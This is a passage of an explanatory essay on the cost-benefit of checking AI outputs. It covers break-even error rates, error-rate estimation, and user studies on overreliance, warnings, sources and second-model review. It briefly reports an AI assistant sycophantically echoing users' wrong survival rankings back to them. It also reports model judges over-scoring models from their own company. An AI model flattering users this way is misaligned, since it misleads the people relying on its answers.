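| Quoting a price | $400 | 80% | $5 | 1.6% |
| Working out a drug dose | $100,000 | 95% | $5 | 0.005% |

For the brainstorm, the formula gives a break-even rate of 250%, which no error rate can reach, so checking every idea is never worthwhile. The user will throw out the bad ones anyway. But once the user picks a name, a mistake could be expensive, so it makes sense to check whether another company owns the name.

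Harm to a patient has no exact price, but the decision to check a drug dose hardly depends on one. Even if the loss were only $10,000, checking would be worth the cost at an error rate of about 1 in 1,900. Anyone who gets a dose from a model should look it up every time.

It is easy to overlook how likely a check is to find an error. Rereading a quote to see whether it sounds right might cost $1 and find 10% of errors. At an error rate of 5%, rereading gains the firm $1 per quote on average, and the full check gains $11. Checks can also reject right answers. If the full check wrongly rejects 2% of correct quotes and the firm loses $50 on each, the break-even error rate rises from 1.6% to about 1.9%.

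### Estimating the error rate

The chance of error is the hardest number to find, and users have to measure it on their own tasks. The test should include routine and awkward cases in their usual proportions, and use the same model, settings and software as the real work.

If the true error rate is p, the chance of getting n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3 ÷ n, the limit used earlier for games without a win. This is the 95% upper bound on the error rate after n answers with no errors, because a model with a higher error rate would get all n right less than 5% of the time. To get the bound below 1.6%, the firm needs to check about 190 quotes and find no errors. If it finds one error, it needs to check about 300 quotes in all, and if it finds two, about 400.

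These numbers hold only if the firm notices every error in the test. If its check finds only 80% of them, the firm needs about 240 clean quotes rather than 190. Old jobs with known answers therefore make better test material.

A firm that already checks every quote only has to write down the results. At ten quotes a week, it would reach 190 in 19 weeks. A firm with two quotes a month would need almost eight years, and the model would change long before then, so that firm should keep checking every quote.

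The bound is also cautious. Someone who starts out thinking that every error rate is equally likely should expect an error rate of 1 ÷ (n + 2) after n clean answers, which falls below 1.6% after about 60. A user could reasonably stop checking every answer then if mistakes are tolerable. Waiting for 190 clean answers better protects a user whose starting assumption was too optimistic.

After that, the firm can check a random sample, such as one quote in ten, chosen before anyone reads the quotes. This will reveal a change in the error rate only slowly. If the rate jumped to 10% and each check had an 80% chance of finding an error, the firm would go through an average of 125 quotes, including the unchecked ones, to find the first error.

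The user should therefore test again whenever the model or the harness changes, because the ARC-AGI-3 results showed that a new harness can matter as much as a new model. Thirty answers without an error rule out an error rate above about 10%. A test of that size would catch a serious decline, but the firm should keep checking every quote until it has more evidence.

Sampling also misses rare but very expensive errors. Suppose one quote in 5,000 has a misplaced decimal point that costs $50,000. The average loss is $10 per quote, enough to justify a $5 check that finds 80% of such errors. But a test of 190 quotes would have a 96% chance of including none of them. The firm should decide in advance which quotes could cause a loss that large, perhaps all those above a certain value, and check every one.

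A lost game can help a user decide what to test first. If a model loses track of the board at tic-tac-toe, a user who relies on it for both letters and schedules with many dependent steps should test the schedules first. But the loss rarely changes whether to check at all, because it matters only when the user's estimated error rate is already close to the break-even point. In the earlier odds calculation, the loss raised the expected error rate only slightly, and both the old and new rates were far above the firm's break-even point.

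### Answering before seeing the advice

Experiments by Jones and colleagues showed that people catch more wrong answers when they get quick feedback on the model's accuracy. Ordinary users seldom get this feedback, but they can get some by checking a random sample of answers.

Another approach is to make people think before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI, not a language model, identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In one version of the task, people had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion. In another they had to wait 30 seconds for it, and in a third they saw it only if they asked.

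These designs reduced overreliance to 48%, from 64% with versions that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. When the AI was wrong, people using these designs chose the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for the immediate versions and 49% for people without any AI. Accuracy across all the meals barely differed (57% against 56%), so people probably rejected more of the AI's good suggestions too. They also found these designs more complex. The three designs worked about equally well, so the experiment isn't evidence that answering first is better than a short wait.

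Answering a question before asking a language model can backfire if the user shows the model their answer. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people ranked items in a survival problem and then discussed the problem with an AI assistant, which often repeated their wrong rankings back to them. Training in how to prompt the assistant reduced this but didn't stop errors from carrying over. It is safer to write the answer down and keep it out of the prompt.

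Professionals may benefit from AI even if they see its answer before giving their own. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

Specific questions can also help. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for pieces of writing. Prompting them to examine the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding mental effort. But the participants thought a "what if" exercise was more helpful, so users may not be good judges of which safeguards work.

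### Warnings and marked uncertainty

A plain warning did surprisingly well in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024). In this experiment, 400 people answered reasoning problems from a law-school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that half of it was wrong. One group saw a reminder to verify it, another saw uncertain words highlighted, and a third saw an argument that implied the answer without stating it. These are the percentages among people whose first answer differed from the advice:

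| Form of the advice | Resisted bad advice | Followed good advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 44 | 66 |
| With a reminder to verify | 56 | 71 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 62 | 52 |
| With the answer only implied | 63 | 58 |

Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between the two columns. Highlighting and implied answers helped people resist bad advice, but people also accepted good advice less often, though those drops could be due to chance. The drop was clearer on a second task, estimating quantities. When the advice left out the final number, the share of people who moved at all towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%.

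None of the three changes significantly improved accuracy on either task. People also tend to stop noticing a warning that never changes, and each participant answered only two questions of each kind, so the experiment can't show whether the reminder would still work on the hundredth answer.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, found that marking uncertainty can discourage people from checking answers. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could open links or search the web before deciding. Some saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each reasoning step, and some saw uncertain words shaded in red.

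Shading the words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Scoring the steps reduced link clicks from 56% to 32% of questions and web searches from 34% to 25%. Accuracy stayed between 62% and 66% in every group. People who saw the scores seem to have used them in place of an outside check, although the same model produced both the scores and the answers.

### Sources and counterarguments

Sources have a better record. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources reduced agreement with wrong answers but also made people slower. When the answer was wrong and had no explanation, people spent 1.39 minutes on a question with sources and 0.89 without. Some of the extra time probably went into resolving conflicts, since 45 participants said they had rejected an answer because its sources contradicted it.

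The danger comes when a source seems to support a wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues studied 46 doctors in dermatology who used CORA, which searches medical texts and cites them in its answers. The doctors answered each question alone, rated whether CORA's sources supported its answer, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong.

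In 48 cases, a doctor who had started with the right answer saw a wrong one from CORA. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported CORA's, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and doctors who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more inclined to think its sources supported it. The trial also had no group without sources, so it can't show how much of the overall improvement came from them.

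The published figures can be used to work out how well it works to check whether any source supports an answer. Three doctors rated each of 192 questions, and CORA got 24 of those wrong. By majority vote, the doctors found no supporting source for 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%), but they also found none for 25 of the 168 right answers, which would be false alarms. If a check costs $5 and a wrong answer loses $400, a check that finds 54% of errors breaks even when 2.3% of answers are wrong, before counting the cost of false alarms. Reading the sources is therefore useful, but it misses nearly half the errors, so a serious decision also calls for evidence that the model didn't supply.

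*Adjust for Trust* (2025) reduced both kinds of mistake by giving people with low trust in the assistant reasons to accept its answer and people with high trust reasons to doubt it. Underreliance fell from 65% to 44% in the low-trust group, and overreliance fell from 56% to 42% in the high-trust group. Each arm of the experiment had only 30 people, and few real products track how much their users trust them, but a user who feels sure of an answer can still ask for the best case against it.

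### Teaching people where a model fails

Warnings about a model's specific weaknesses seem more useful than general advice to be cautious. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* with 20 people, all doctoral students in language technology or their friends. Participants said whether they would use the model for each of a set of questions, both before and after a lesson on its strengths and weaknesses.

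After the lesson, 18 of the 20 participants were better at predicting when the model would fail. Their accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about general facts but fell from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios. Participants seem to have applied lessons to the wrong questions, as someone might stop using a model for spreadsheets after hearing that it is bad at tic-tac-toe. Everyone in the study received a lesson and answered the same questions twice, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

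Knowing when to distrust a model doesn't give people the right answer, either. An earlier study, which Stringham and colleagues partly repeated, found that similar lessons didn't make people more accurate when they answered with the model's help.

Better models may also have fewer weaknesses that users can be taught to recognise. Stringham and colleagues looked for types of question that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. On a set of school mathematics problems, five such types accounted for 38% of GPT-3.5's errors, but GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11%. A user who had learned to watch for that type would still have had no warning of the other 89% of GPT-4o's errors.

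General training has had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that middle-school students who took a short workshop were less willing to accept vague prompts and asked more follow-up questions. But according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 20 hours of training didn't protect doctors from planted errors in ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% of the doctors who saw those errors chose to consult ChatGPT.

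### Asking another model to check

A second model can check the first at little cost, but the two may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models marking other models' answers gave weaker models higher scores than they deserved, especially models from the marker's own company. This happened because the marker counts a wrong answer as right when it has chosen the same one.

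Adding more models helps less than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten models acting as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Even checking answers with a different kind of system may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a specialised type of judging model and found that they tended to make errors on the same cases. The language models repeated nearly all of one specialised model's confident errors, even at high effort.

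A second model can still be worth using. One that costs 10 cents per quote and finds 40% of the errors would pay for itself at almost any error rate. But if the first model gets 5% of quotes wrong, about 3% will still be wrong after the second model reviews them. That is above the 1.6% break-even rate, so the firm should still make the $5 check. To learn how many errors the second model finds, the firm can test it on some of the first model's known mistakes, as Hossain and colleagues suggest doing with a small set of trusted examples.

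### Checking only what looks odd

Ryser and colleagues found that some of the users they surveyed checked an answer only when something about it seemed wrong. Users who do this miss fluently worded errors and get a false idea of how many errors there are.

If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a user who checks the 100 that look odd might find 30 of the errors. The other 20 would be among the 900 unchecked answers, an error rate of 2.2%, but the user may assume those answers are fine. For the firm's quotes, that rate would be high enough to justify checking all 900. The user could roughly estimate how many errors they are missing by checking a random sample of the answers that look fine.

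The difficulty of checking can also distort the choice of what to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an automated system more as its output gets harder to verify. Difficulty is a good reason to skip a check when little is at stake, but it doesn't make the answer any more likely to be right. If the stakes are high and the user doesn't have the time or means to check, they may be better off not using the answer.

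### Stopping after a run of good answers

A short run of good answers can make people careless. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

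Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the system's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The early suggestions were good for every radiologist, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop was due to them. The suggestions were also simulated, and the system wasn't a language model.

Ten correct suggestions are weak evidence. By the 95% standard, they are compatible with an error rate as high as 26%, and the error rate over the next 40 mammograms was 30%. To avoid stopping too soon, a user can decide in advance how many correct answers they need, counting only those they have checked.
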